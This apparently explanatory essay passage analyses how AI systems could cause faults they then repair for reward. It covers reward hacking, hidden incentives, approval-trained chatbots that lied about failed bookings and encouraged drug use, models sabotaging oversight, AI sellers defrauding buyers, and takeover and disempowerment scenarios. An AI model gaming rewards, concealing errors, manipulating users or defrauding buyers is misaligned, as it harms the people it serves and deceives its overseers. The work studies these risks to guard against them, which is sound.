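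### Paying for repairs

Like the score-chaser described earlier, a system that earns a reward of 1 for each repair can gain by causing faults.

A machine that is either working or broken shows how much this matters. The system can leave a working machine alone or break it. If the machine is broken, the system repairs it and earns a reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the discount factor that Turner and colleagues call γ.

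If the system breaks the machine and repairs it in turn, it earns 1 on every second step:

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7

If the system leaves the machine alone, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance at each step that a fault arises by itself. Write V for the value of starting with a sound machine and W for the value of starting with a broken one:

V = 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05W)

W = 1 + 0.9V

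These give V = 0.045/0.1045, or about 0.43. Breaking the machine is therefore worth eleven times as much as waiting. More frequent natural faults would narrow the gap, but breaking the machine would still be worth more unless it would fail at every step anyway.

A system can learn this pattern without planning ahead. A simple learning program keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. Early on, it sometimes breaks the machine by chance. The repair that follows earns a reward of 1, and the program credits part of that reward to the earlier act of breaking the machine. After enough repetitions, the number for breaking the machine is higher than the one for leaving it alone.

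The company could make breaking the machine worse than waiting by deducting more than about 0.82 for each fault the system causes. But if the company traced only one in ten of these faults to the system, the deduction would have to be ten times as large.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Something like this happened in an early reinforcement learning experiment, which Randløv and Alstrøm describe in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but they didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

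A university presentation by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. An agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. With no discounting, an agent that repeats this forever eventually collects more than it would by reaching the goal.

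The bicycle agent undoes its progress by riding away from the goal, and can then earn the reward for making that progress again. The grid system does the same by breaking the machine.

### Potential-based rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known bugs of this sort to the form of the extra rewards and showed how to avoid them. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ, which is a number for how good it is to be there. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

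F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3 as well as the usual 1. A step forward and then back therefore loses 2 instead of earning 1.

For the machine, let the potential be 1 when it is sound and 0 when it is broken. The rewards are then:

| What happens to the machine | Reward |
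|---|---|
| It breaks | −1 |
| The system repairs it | 0.9 |
| It stays sound | −0.1 |

Breaking the machine and repairing it earns −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19 every two steps, and −0.19/(1 − 0.81) is −1. Keeping the machine sound for ever earns −0.1/(1 − 0.9), which is also −1. In fact, every policy that starts from a sound machine earns the same total, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

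(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

Only the starting potential is left, so the system gains nothing by breaking the machine. The company doesn't need to know who caused a fault, because the system loses 1 whenever the machine breaks.

If the total reward is the same for every policy, the system also has no reason to look after the machine. The company still needs a main reward for what it wants, such as 1 for each step on which the machine starts out sound. Under this reward alone, only repairing natural faults is worth 9.6, while breaking the machine and repairing it is worth 5.3. Adding the potential-based reward lowers both values by 1, so the gap stays the same. The potential-based reward is meant to help the system learn faster by rewarding a repair straight away.

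Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward never changes which policies are best, even when the main reward is a bad one. If the company kept giving a reward of 1 for each repair and added the potential-based reward on top, breaking the machine would still be the best policy. The potential-based reward therefore has to replace the reward for repairs.

Designers don't always use the remedy, even though it is more than 25 years old. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler extra rewards that lack this guarantee.

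### When the measure is wrong

The effect of rewarding a working system also depends on how the company decides whether the system works. In the usual thought experiment, an owner rewards a cleaning robot for each mess it clears up, which gives it a reason to make messes. The owner could instead reward it for a room with little visible clutter. Dharna and colleagues point out that the robot might then put things in the wrong cabinets or push them under tables. Both robots are hypothetical, unlike the bicycle agent.

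*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical example involving a power grid. A coding agent maintains the grid's software and earns reward for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Such a blackout would be an accident, because the agent isn't trying to cause a crisis or get credit for ending one.

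Another remedy is to reward good behaviour only when the result is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it could earn points for how it went about a task without getting the answer right. The paper proposes giving those points only when the answer is correct. A similar rule would stop the grid system from collecting rewards for sham repairs. But it wouldn't stop the system from breaking machines and repairing them properly, because the machines would work afterwards.

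### Hidden incentives

Making the system short-sighted may not solve the problem. If γ is 0, the system gains nothing by breaking the machine, because the reward for the repair comes a step later. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that systems trained only on immediate results can still end up sacrificing them for later ones.

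Krueger and colleagues were studying systems that improve their scores by changing their own inputs. For example, a news service might judge its recommendation system by how well it predicts what readers click on. The system could raise its score by learning to predict better, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the system wouldn't learn it even with unlimited capacity and experience.

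In their first test, a system predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the system guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, so a bad guess now makes the next prediction easier.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

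| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that learns only from its immediate reward should defect every time. Despite its name, cooperation counts as a failure here, because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward for later reward.

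With ordinary training, the systems almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, which trains many systems side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly changes settings such as how fast each system learns. Systems in large populations often failed, although each still learned only from immediate results. A system that happened to make its own future easier scored better, so the training process copied it. Failures were more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual systems, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

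Short-sighted training sometimes failed even without a population. In one set of five runs, Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight and used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward expected from each action. In three of the runs, the agent still cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. They think this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with higher rewards.

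Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Population-based training made the recommendation systems accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. At the same accuracy, this training produced larger changes only in systems more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit the effect. They built the simulation so that recommendations would change the readers, so it shows that selection can strengthen such an effect where one exists, but not how large the effect is in real news services.

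The same thing could happen with grid maintenance. Suppose a developer runs slightly different versions of its system at a hundred companies. Every few months, it replaces the versions that have made the fewest repairs with copies of those that have made the most. A version that tends to skimp on routine maintenance will have more faults to repair, so its copies will spread. No version has to represent the fact that neglect leads to repairs. A seller could have the same effect by deciding which products to keep.

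Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each system to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another system benefits from whatever it did. This brought failures close to the ordinary level in most variants of the two tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. On the grid, it would mean regularly moving each version of the AI to a different company, so that a version that neglected a transformer wouldn't be there to earn the reward for repairing it.

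### Training on approval

The electricity company could stop counting repairs and instead train the system on whether the managers like its work. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this kind of training on a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

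The chatbot learned to manipulate users within a few rounds. In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when such users made up only 2 per cent of the total, it learned to identify them from hints about their character and target them, while behaving normally with everyone else.

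Adding safety training throughout the process barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues used language models as the users in their experiment and designed some of them to reward manipulation, so the results can't show how many real people would reward it. The experiment also used a much weaker model than today's, although the researchers expected more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective. It measured manipulation rather than reliance. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were clearly attached to it, but their campaign doesn't show that training on approval caused the attachment.

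Training on approval seems more likely to teach a system to hide faults than to cause them. The booking chatbot gained by concealing an error, and a grid system could likewise get better ratings by not reporting a worn transformer. Causing an outage would improve its ratings only if the managers were more grateful for the repair than annoyed by the outage. Some managers might be, if they resemble the voters in Healy and Malhotra's study, who rewarded disaster relief but not prevention.

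### Faults that a model makes and then fixes

No clear public case has turned up of an AI agent in ordinary use causing a fault and then getting credit for fixing it. The closest case comes from language model training. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to answer a question, argue against their own answer, rule on the argument and then give a final answer. They point out that if training rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer, the model can get more reward by making its first answer worse and then correcting it. They write that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but give no numbers with the remark to show how often it happens.

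How much a model could gain depends on the details of the reward. For comparison, Abbasloo and Cheng also used SCoRe, a method from 2024 in which a model answers a question, hears that there might be an error, and answers again. In the method's second stage, each correct answer earns 1, and the model also receives a bonus of

10 × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are correct and 0 if they aren't. A model that gets both answers right earns 2. If it gets the first wrong and the second right, it earns 11.

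The bonus isn't a true potential-based reward. The model loses 10 for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, as it would under such a reward, but it doesn't lose 10 for getting the first answer wrong. The grid system would be in the same position if it could choose whether the machine started out broken and still earn the full reward for repairing it.

Abbasloo and Cheng's own reward removes this advantage by also giving credit for a correct first answer. A model that gets everything right scores 2.4. If it gets the first answer wrong but the ruling and the final answer right, it usually scores 1.4. It can score 2.4 if the answer it argued for was also wrong, but never more, so it gains nothing by spoiling its first answer.

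The runs they report show no sign of spoiling with either reward. Their own method raised the accuracy of first answers from 53.3 to 55.6 per cent on one model and from 27.0 to 36.9 per cent on another. SCoRe raised it to 55.3 and 32.9 per cent, despite the large bonus. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but the models didn't pursue it. One reason may be that SCoRe's first stage keeps first answers close to those of the original model. The models may also have rarely given a wrong answer to a question they could then get right, which would have left training little to reinforce.

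Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, trained models to check their own answers and try again only if they found a mistake. In one variant, the model learned to call every answer wrong, which gave it extra turns. This is closer to exaggerating a threat than manufacturing a crisis. In their main method, a first answer gets no credit for a later correction, so training doesn't directly reward the model for deliberately getting the first answer wrong. Krueger and colleagues tested the same kind of short-sightedness, which might not prevent this behavior if a developer also chose between versions of the model.

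Agents that repair computer systems sometimes leave the underlying problem in place. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes agents that intentionally used a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix to pass the checks on their work. The agents didn't cause the original fault. But if a company paid for each repair, a temporary one could lead to another payment when the fault came back.

Some developers reward agents for making faults on purpose. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent puts bugs into software and another tries to fix them. The bug-maker earns the most when the other agent can fix a bug only occasionally. The developers want the bugs as training material, and the bug-maker gets no credit for the repairs, so this isn't deceptive. But the reward favours the kind of fault that a manufactured crisis needs, one that is hard but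 not impossible to repair.

### Where habit ends and planning begins

The table that learns to break the machine is a few numbers, not a planning agent. None of those numbers represents the managers or their permission to control the equipment.

Habits and plans differ most clearly when circumstances change. Suppose the company tells the system that repairs no longer earn anything. A planner that was breaking the machine for the reward can stop immediately, whereas a habit would continue until enough unrewarded repairs had weakened it. If the company instead disabled the switch that the system had been using to cause faults, a planner might look for another way to cause them, but the table has no entry for any other way.

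This line is harder to draw for a language model, which might have a habit and also be able to predict its effects. Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative chatbots a private space in which to reason before replying. Some of the reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but most of it was a distorted justification of whatever the training had rewarded. The models hadn't reasoned this way during training, so they can't have learned to manipulate people through it. If a grid system wrote down a plan to cause an outage, the plan might similarly be a justification for a habit it already had.

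A system that causes faults out of habit is still only pursuing a higher score, but training could bring it closer to manufacturing crises if authority also led to higher rewards. A system with direct control of the equipment can repair faults faster and so earn more reward, which means training might reinforce whatever it did before the managers gave it control, including causing outages.

But training would have to connect an outage with rewards that came months later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has only about 0.003 per cent of its full value. Selection between versions might make the connection more easily. A developer that kept the versions with the best recent results could end up keeping those that had gained control by causing outages.

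### From small faults to large crises

A system that learns to cause small faults does not necessarily have a reason to cause larger ones. If every repair earns a reward of 1, the system does best with faults it can repair quickly. Suppose a large fault takes ten steps to repair instead of one. Causing and repairing large faults is then worth about 0.5, compared with 4.7 for small ones, so each large repair would have to earn about nine times as much to match. The system would therefore tend to cause many minor faults, which are less likely to alarm the managers into giving it more control.

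The company could change this without meaning to. If it based the reward on the number of households the system reconnected, fixing a single regional blackout might earn more reward than fixing hundreds of local faults.

A model that learns to cheat on small tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini model that learned to cheat on the tests that checked its code. As training continued, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools and more likely to sabotage oversight. A comparison model that didn't learn to cheat became less likely to do these things.

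The evidence from the manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained is less clear. The chatbots often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and sometimes did better. Their bad behaviour may have been limited to the situations where training had rewarded it, or the tests may have missed it.

Neither experiment involved damage to equipment, and gaining authority from a city blackout takes much more than cheating on a coding test. The system has to keep the damage under control, hide its part and adapt to what the managers do over several months. A habit learned on small faults probably wouldn't be enough for that, but it could still cause a large crisis by accident. A system that skimps on maintenance because minor repairs earn rewards might cause only a few faults in summer, but the same neglect could bring down the whole grid in a very cold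 week.

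## How markets could produce the pattern without a plan

Buyers can spread a bad maintenance habit just as training can. Suppose electricity companies choose between two AI maintenance systems, Steady, which prevents most faults, and Patchy, which skimps on routine checks but repairs faults quickly. Patchy's developer doesn't realise that skimping leaves it more faults to repair. After a bad winter, some companies assign more of their equipment to the system that got them through it. If this makes Patchy's contracts multiply faster than Steady's, Patchy will gradually take over the market, even though neither the system nor its seller is trying to create a need for it.

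Suppose, with invented numbers, that each Steady contract leads to one contract the next year and each Patchy contract leads to 1.2. If Patchy has a share b of all contracts this year, its share next year is

1.2b/(1.2b + 1 − b)

If Patchy starts with 10 per cent of the market, it has 12 per cent after one year and 81 per cent after twenty.

Now suppose some of Patchy's customers notice that they have too many faults and give up on AI maintenance altogether. Patchy's share of the remaining contracts depends on how many leave:

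| Year | Nobody leaves | 10% leave each year | 25% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| 10 | 41% | 19% | 4% |
| 20 | 81% | 34% | 1% |

If a proportion n of Patchy's customers leaves each year, Patchy loses market share when 1.2 × (1 − n) is below 1, so n has to be above about 17 per cent. Where those customers go also matters, because if 10 per cent switch to Steady each year, Patchy's share levels off at 40 per cent.

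The example assumes that faults help sell AI maintenance. If most managers responded to a bad winter by buying new transformers, Patchy might have no advantage. Customers also have to be able to notice the problem, and a company that has only used Patchy doesn't know how many of its faults Steady would have prevented.

### Services that buyers can't judge

Economists call a service a credence good if buyers often can't tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast such services with clothes, which people can inspect before they buy, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. After a transformer repair, the managers can see that the power is back on, but not whether the transformer needed three new parts. The seller can do unnecessary work (overtreatment), do too little (undertreatment), or charge for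 work it never did (overcharging).

Taxi rides in an unfamiliar city are a simple example. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment in Athens in which five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes. They worked in groups of three: one gave the destination in Greek, another added that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study with 174 rides, explains that hidden GPS devices recorded each route, which let the researchers work out the correct fare.

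Drivers hardly ever took apparent locals on detours, while the detours for the other two types of passenger were about twice as long on average. Drivers overcharged about one in five English speakers, compared with about one in twenty Greek speakers, though most drivers were honest.

Computer repairers also charge more when customers seem to expect an expensive problem. For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) loosened the memory modules in otherwise working laptops and sent the laptops to 119 German repair shops. A repairer only had to push the modules back in. When customers offered no explanation for the fault, shops charged an average of €38. When customers wrongly suggested that the main board might be to blame, the average was €85, or €67 excluding one €450 bill. A correct guess didn't reduce the price.

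Shops also claimed to have done unnecessary work in 22 per cent of cases where customers made the wrong guess or said they would pay up to €200 without further discussion, compared with 7 per cent of other cases.

Medical experts can behave the same way. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28 per cent of them recommended treatment.

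These experts sold customers something unnecessary but didn't break anything, which is closer to exaggerating a threat than to manufacturing a crisis. The experiments therefore show that sellers can profit from buyers' ignorance, but not that sellers often cause the damage they repair.

### Induced demand in medicine

Health economists have studied a related problem for decades. They say a doctor induces demand by influencing what a patient wants against the doctor's own view of the patient's best interests. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) reviews the evidence, some of which is weak. An early study found that a 10 per cent increase in surgeons per head led to 3 per cent more operations. But surgeons may move to places where people want more surgery, and when other researchers applied a similar method to obstetricians, it implied that having more of them caused more births.

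Later studies looked for changes in doctors' incomes that were unrelated to patients' needs. In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, Gruber and Owings used the 13.5 per cent fall in American fertility between 1970 and 1982, which left obstetricians with fewer births to attend. They found that obstetricians performed more caesareans, which paid better than other births. A 5 per cent fall in income raised the caesarean rate by about one percentage point.

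Another approach is to compare patients who know different amounts about medicine. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) studied births in California and Texas and found that mothers who were doctors were 7 to 9 per cent less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers. It also compared ordinary hospitals, which typically earned more from caesareans, with hospitals owned by health insurers, which had a reason to avoid them. Mothers who weren't doctors had more caesareans where the operation was profitable, but the rate for doctors was the same in both. Doctors differ from other patients in many ways, but it's hard to think of a difference other than medical knowledge that would explain both results.

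Induced demand isn't universal. *Physician agency in China* notes that Norwegian studies found no evidence of it. Overtreatment can also be unintentional. *Overuse of medical imaging and effects of payer-provider integration* lists limited knowledge, habit, fear of malpractice claims and patients' expectations among the causes of unnecessary scans, alongside money. A clinic might sincerely believe in a scan that happens to be profitable and use the profits to open more clinics that offer it, creating extra demand that nobody planned.

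### What carries over to AI

In each of these markets, the same supplier decides what the customer needs and provides it, the customer can't easily check whether they need it, and the supplier earns more by doing more work.

AI maintenance would have all three if a developer charged for each repair and its system decided what needed repairing. If the customer paid a fixed yearly fee instead, the developer would save money if its system did fewer inspections. Johnson reports a similar problem in medicine, where doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient spend less time with patients and provide less care.

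Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, describe a tendency for sellers to provide or charge more when they think the buyer won't care about the cost. An electricity company that can pass repair costs on to households may be that kind of buyer.

Security is harder to judge than maintenance. If a company buys an AI defence and has no break-ins for a year, the defence may have worked or nobody may have attacked. Advice is easier to judge in one respect, because a customer can put the same question to another model in seconds. But two models with similar training may make the same mistake.

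AI sellers can also behave dishonestly when nobody has told them to. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) set up markets in which four copies of GPT-5.1 sold repairs to four other copies. Each buyer was equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and only the seller knew which. A large repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a small one cost 2 and fixed only small problems. A successful repair was worth 10 to the buyer.

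Without any rules, a selfish seller does best by always doing the small repair and charging for the large one. Sellers told to be selfish tried to defraud buyers when they could, and so did sellers given no special instructions. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part, but the fraud continued. Sellers rarely cheated when told to care about fairness or everyone's total benefit. These were simulations with one model and invented payoffs, so they can't show how common fraud would be in a real market. They suggest a seller's honesty may depend heavily on the goal its developer or owner gives it.

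### Selling both attack and defence

Hacking is probably the clearest current case of AI companies supplying protection against a danger that their own products increase. A model good at finding flaws in software can help attackers break in or help defenders fix the flaws first.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic's models can also hack, as the three break-ins during its tests showed.

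One criticism is that a company in this position profits from the fear its own models create. It also knows more than its customers about how dangerous those models are, which is close to the problem Petra Molnar raised. If customers can judge neither the threat nor the defence, they are buying a credence good, because they can't tell whether they need it or whether it works.

The companies can reply that attackers would get these abilities anyway. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which gives this some support, but four months is useful time for fixing flaws. The reply also works better for one company than for the whole industry. Each developer can point out that its rivals would go ahead without it, but together they make the danger arrive sooner.

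Even if the criticism is fair, it doesn't show that the companies manufactured the need for protection. Better coding ability improves both attack and defence, so the same advance produces the threat and the remedy. As with the score-chaser's faults, the test for a manufactured need is whether a company would have built the model if it had expected to sell no defences. A company that wanted a model that was better at programming would still have built it, because customers pay for programming whether or not they worry about hackers.

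Market selection could still strengthen the pattern. If attacks increase demand for defences, companies that sell defences will have more money to build stronger models, some of which will be better at attacking. This could happen even if every company would prefer fewer attacks. But the money goes to the company, so a misaligned AI wouldn't automatically benefit.

### Gradual disempowerment

The same kind of process could affect a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and workers spend their wages on things they want. A government that depends on taxes from those wages also has a reason to keep citizens productive and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their influence over the economy and the government.

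They describe several pressures in this direction. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to faster rivals that don't. Developers can copy an AI in moments, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers have to follow labour laws and pay payroll taxes that don't apply to AI. And if people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to learn it.

That last pressure could produce dependence on AI without a crisis. If an electricity company expects AI to do all its maintenance within five years, it may stop training engineers now. Five years later it would have no alternative to the AI, or in Emerson's terms no substitute, even if the AI had turned out worse than expected.

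Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through investments or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford even necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

One objection is that technology has usually created new work. Bales notes that computers created a need for IT support, and that AI could also make people more productive at the tasks it doesn't take over. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, whereas AI could learn the new jobs too. Their reply is good if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost all mental work, but much weaker if people keep an advantage in some important jobs.

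People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be hard because companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and then use that influence to become richer. But voters and governments would still have a great deal of power in the early stages, when it would matter most, so the argument only gives reasons they might fail to act in time.

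Another objection is that AIs loyal to their users could warn them and help them coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making individual AIs loyal would be enough. An AI that faithfully serves one company might help it replace its workers, and every other company might do the same. For the objection to succeed, people would also need AIs or institutions that served their shared interests.

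### Crises that make each other worse

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a crisis, whereas the polycrisis model that Bales describes involves many. In that model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, which together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects and could result in an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Most of the argument for the second claim is about society's ability to respond. Cyberattacks and accidents could use up money and attention, much as Covid-19 at its worst left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest, while disinformation could make it harder to agree on what was wrong. Wealthy people might also do less to help if they could buy protection from the damage. A government facing all these problems would cope badly with a blackout it could otherwise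 have handled.

Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. A few people or states could gain extreme power, society could gradually hand control to AI systems, or power-seeking AIs could take over. The takeover would involve AIs that plan, but the crises before it could arise without them. Those crises would give a misaligned AI plenty to exploit, and so less reason to manufacture its own.

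Bales deliberately leaves out of his model the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. He also mentions that dramatic accidents might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. He aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, so the paper gives little indication of how likely one is.

### Competition, reputation, liability and audits

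Competition can spread Patchy or get rid of it, depending on whether buyers can compare fault rates. Evidence from other markets is mixed. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used the German Automobile Association's tests of garages and found that stronger competition reduced the incentive to defraud customers. But Gottschalk and colleagues found that the number of dentists nearby made no significant difference to overtreatment. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend unnecessary work, perhaps because they had free time.

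*How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* describes two studies with opposite results. In Taiwan, having more doctors in a specialty reduced induced demand. In Japan, hospitals did more MRI scans when more of their neighbours had scanners, because they needed to recover the cost of the machines. AI developers also have large investments to recover, so the Japanese result may apply better to them.

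Reputation does help customers. In a second experiment, Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same kind of laptop to 58 shops in Berlin. Shops with below-average ratings charged about €60, compared with €43 for the better-rated ones. But among reviews that Yelp considered less reliable, positive ones were associated with higher prices, which suggests that some may have been fake. Customers also wrote mainly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked. Patchy might score very well on both, because it repairs faults quickly.

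Liability makes the seller responsible for solving the problem. In the market that Erlei and Meub studied, theory predicts that this doubles the total gains from trade, from 12 to 24, because buyers with large problems get the repair they need. In simulations of a single round, liability also led all the AI buyers to take part. However, in similar simulations in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), AI sellers under liability always overcharged unless they were instructed to care about fairness.

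An electricity company could go further and make the developer pay for every outage, whatever the cause. Nobody would then have to prove that Patchy had neglected a transformer. But the developer would also have to pay for outages caused by storms, so it would charge more or refuse the contract. The company might also take less care of equipment that the developer was responsible for.

Audits can reveal what work a seller did, but buyers have to know how to use the information. A seller that charges 7 for the large repair and 3 for the small one, and earns 1 either way, has no reason to do the wrong one. Human buyers could in principle look for prices like these, but the AI buyers mostly looked for low prices. Letting them verify the repair worked no better overall than having no rules.

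Sellers may also provide more of whatever auditors find hard to assess. *Physician behavior for “invisible” treatment* compared herbal and conventional medicine for South Korean traffic accident victims covered by car insurance. Reviewers find herbal treatment harder to evaluate and are less likely to reject it. The study found signs that doctors took advantage of this, but it was observational, so other differences between the two kinds of medicine could explain the result.

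An auditor who checked only whether each repair was necessary would approve Patchy's work, because the faults are real. Comparing fault rates at similar companies that use different systems would be much more likely to reveal the problem.

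## How to tell a deliberate AI-made crisis from an accident

Attribution means establishing who or what caused a crisis and whether it was deliberate. It is harder than detection because engineers can notice that an AI took an unauthorised action without knowing why. For example, comparing fault rates might show that Patchy's customers have too many outages, but not whether the system meant to cause them.

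### Four questions

Suppose a city loses power and the electricity company suspects its AI maintenance system. Investigators have four questions to answer:

1. Did an AI cause the outage?
2. Did the AI act outside its instructions?
3. Did it foresee the harm?
4. Did it act in order to make people depend on it?

The answer to all four questions is yes in a manufactured crisis, but evidence for one answer doesn't settle the next question. Records might show that the grid system opened a switch just before the lights went out, but an engineer may have told it to. If nobody did, the system may have been protecting a transformer without realising that another line would overload. It might even have predicted the outage and accepted it without wanting anything the harm would bring, as grid operators do when they cut off some customers to save the rest of the network.

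An AI's instructions can be hard to pin down, since people rarely list everything it shouldn't do. The circumstances also matter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on research into human error, which separates an unsafe act from the conditions that made it likely. If a maintenance system opens the wrong switch because someone mislabelled it, that is a different kind of mistake from ignoring a correct label.

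### How far the evidence goes

Investigators often begin by asking who benefited. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, shows how little the answer may tell them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the outage was deliberate than if it wasn't. Suppose an AI deliberately causes 1 in 1,000 serious outages, so the odds that an outage was deliberate start at 1 to 999. Investigators then learn that the AI's provider won a bigger contract afterwards, which they think is five times more likely after a deliberate outage. Later they find logs that seem to contain a plan to cause the outage, which they judge to be a further 1,000 times more likely if it was deliberate.

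| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| The provider benefited | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| Logs describe a plan | 5,000 to 999 | 83% |

The bigger contract is weak evidence of a deliberate crisis because companies that sell repairs also benefit from accidents. The logs are strong evidence only if accidents hardly ever leave similar ones. If 1 per cent of accidents did, perhaps because an AI invented a justification afterwards or another agent altered the records, the second ratio would be at most 100 and the probability at most 33 per cent.

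The starting figure is even harder to defend, because nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate it. If the AI deliberately causes only 1 in 100,000 serious outages, the same evidence gives a probability of about 5 per cent, instead of 83, that the outage was deliberate. The company can still take simple precautions, such as copying the logs and freezing the system's permissions, when the probability is well below 5 per cent.

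Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. Two log files that copy the same entry count only once.

### Lucia de Berk

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk spent years in prison after people misread this kind of evidence. A statistician told a court that the chance of a nurse being on duty for so many suspicious incidents by coincidence was 1 in 342 million. In 2003 the court gave her a life sentence for murdering patients and trying to murder others, and an appeal court convicted her of seven murders the following year. Another court acquitted her in 2010.

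Even if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been correct, it would only have been the probability that an innocent nurse would have such a record. To work out the probability that de Berk was innocent, the court also needed to know how rare murderous nurses are and how often one would have the same record.

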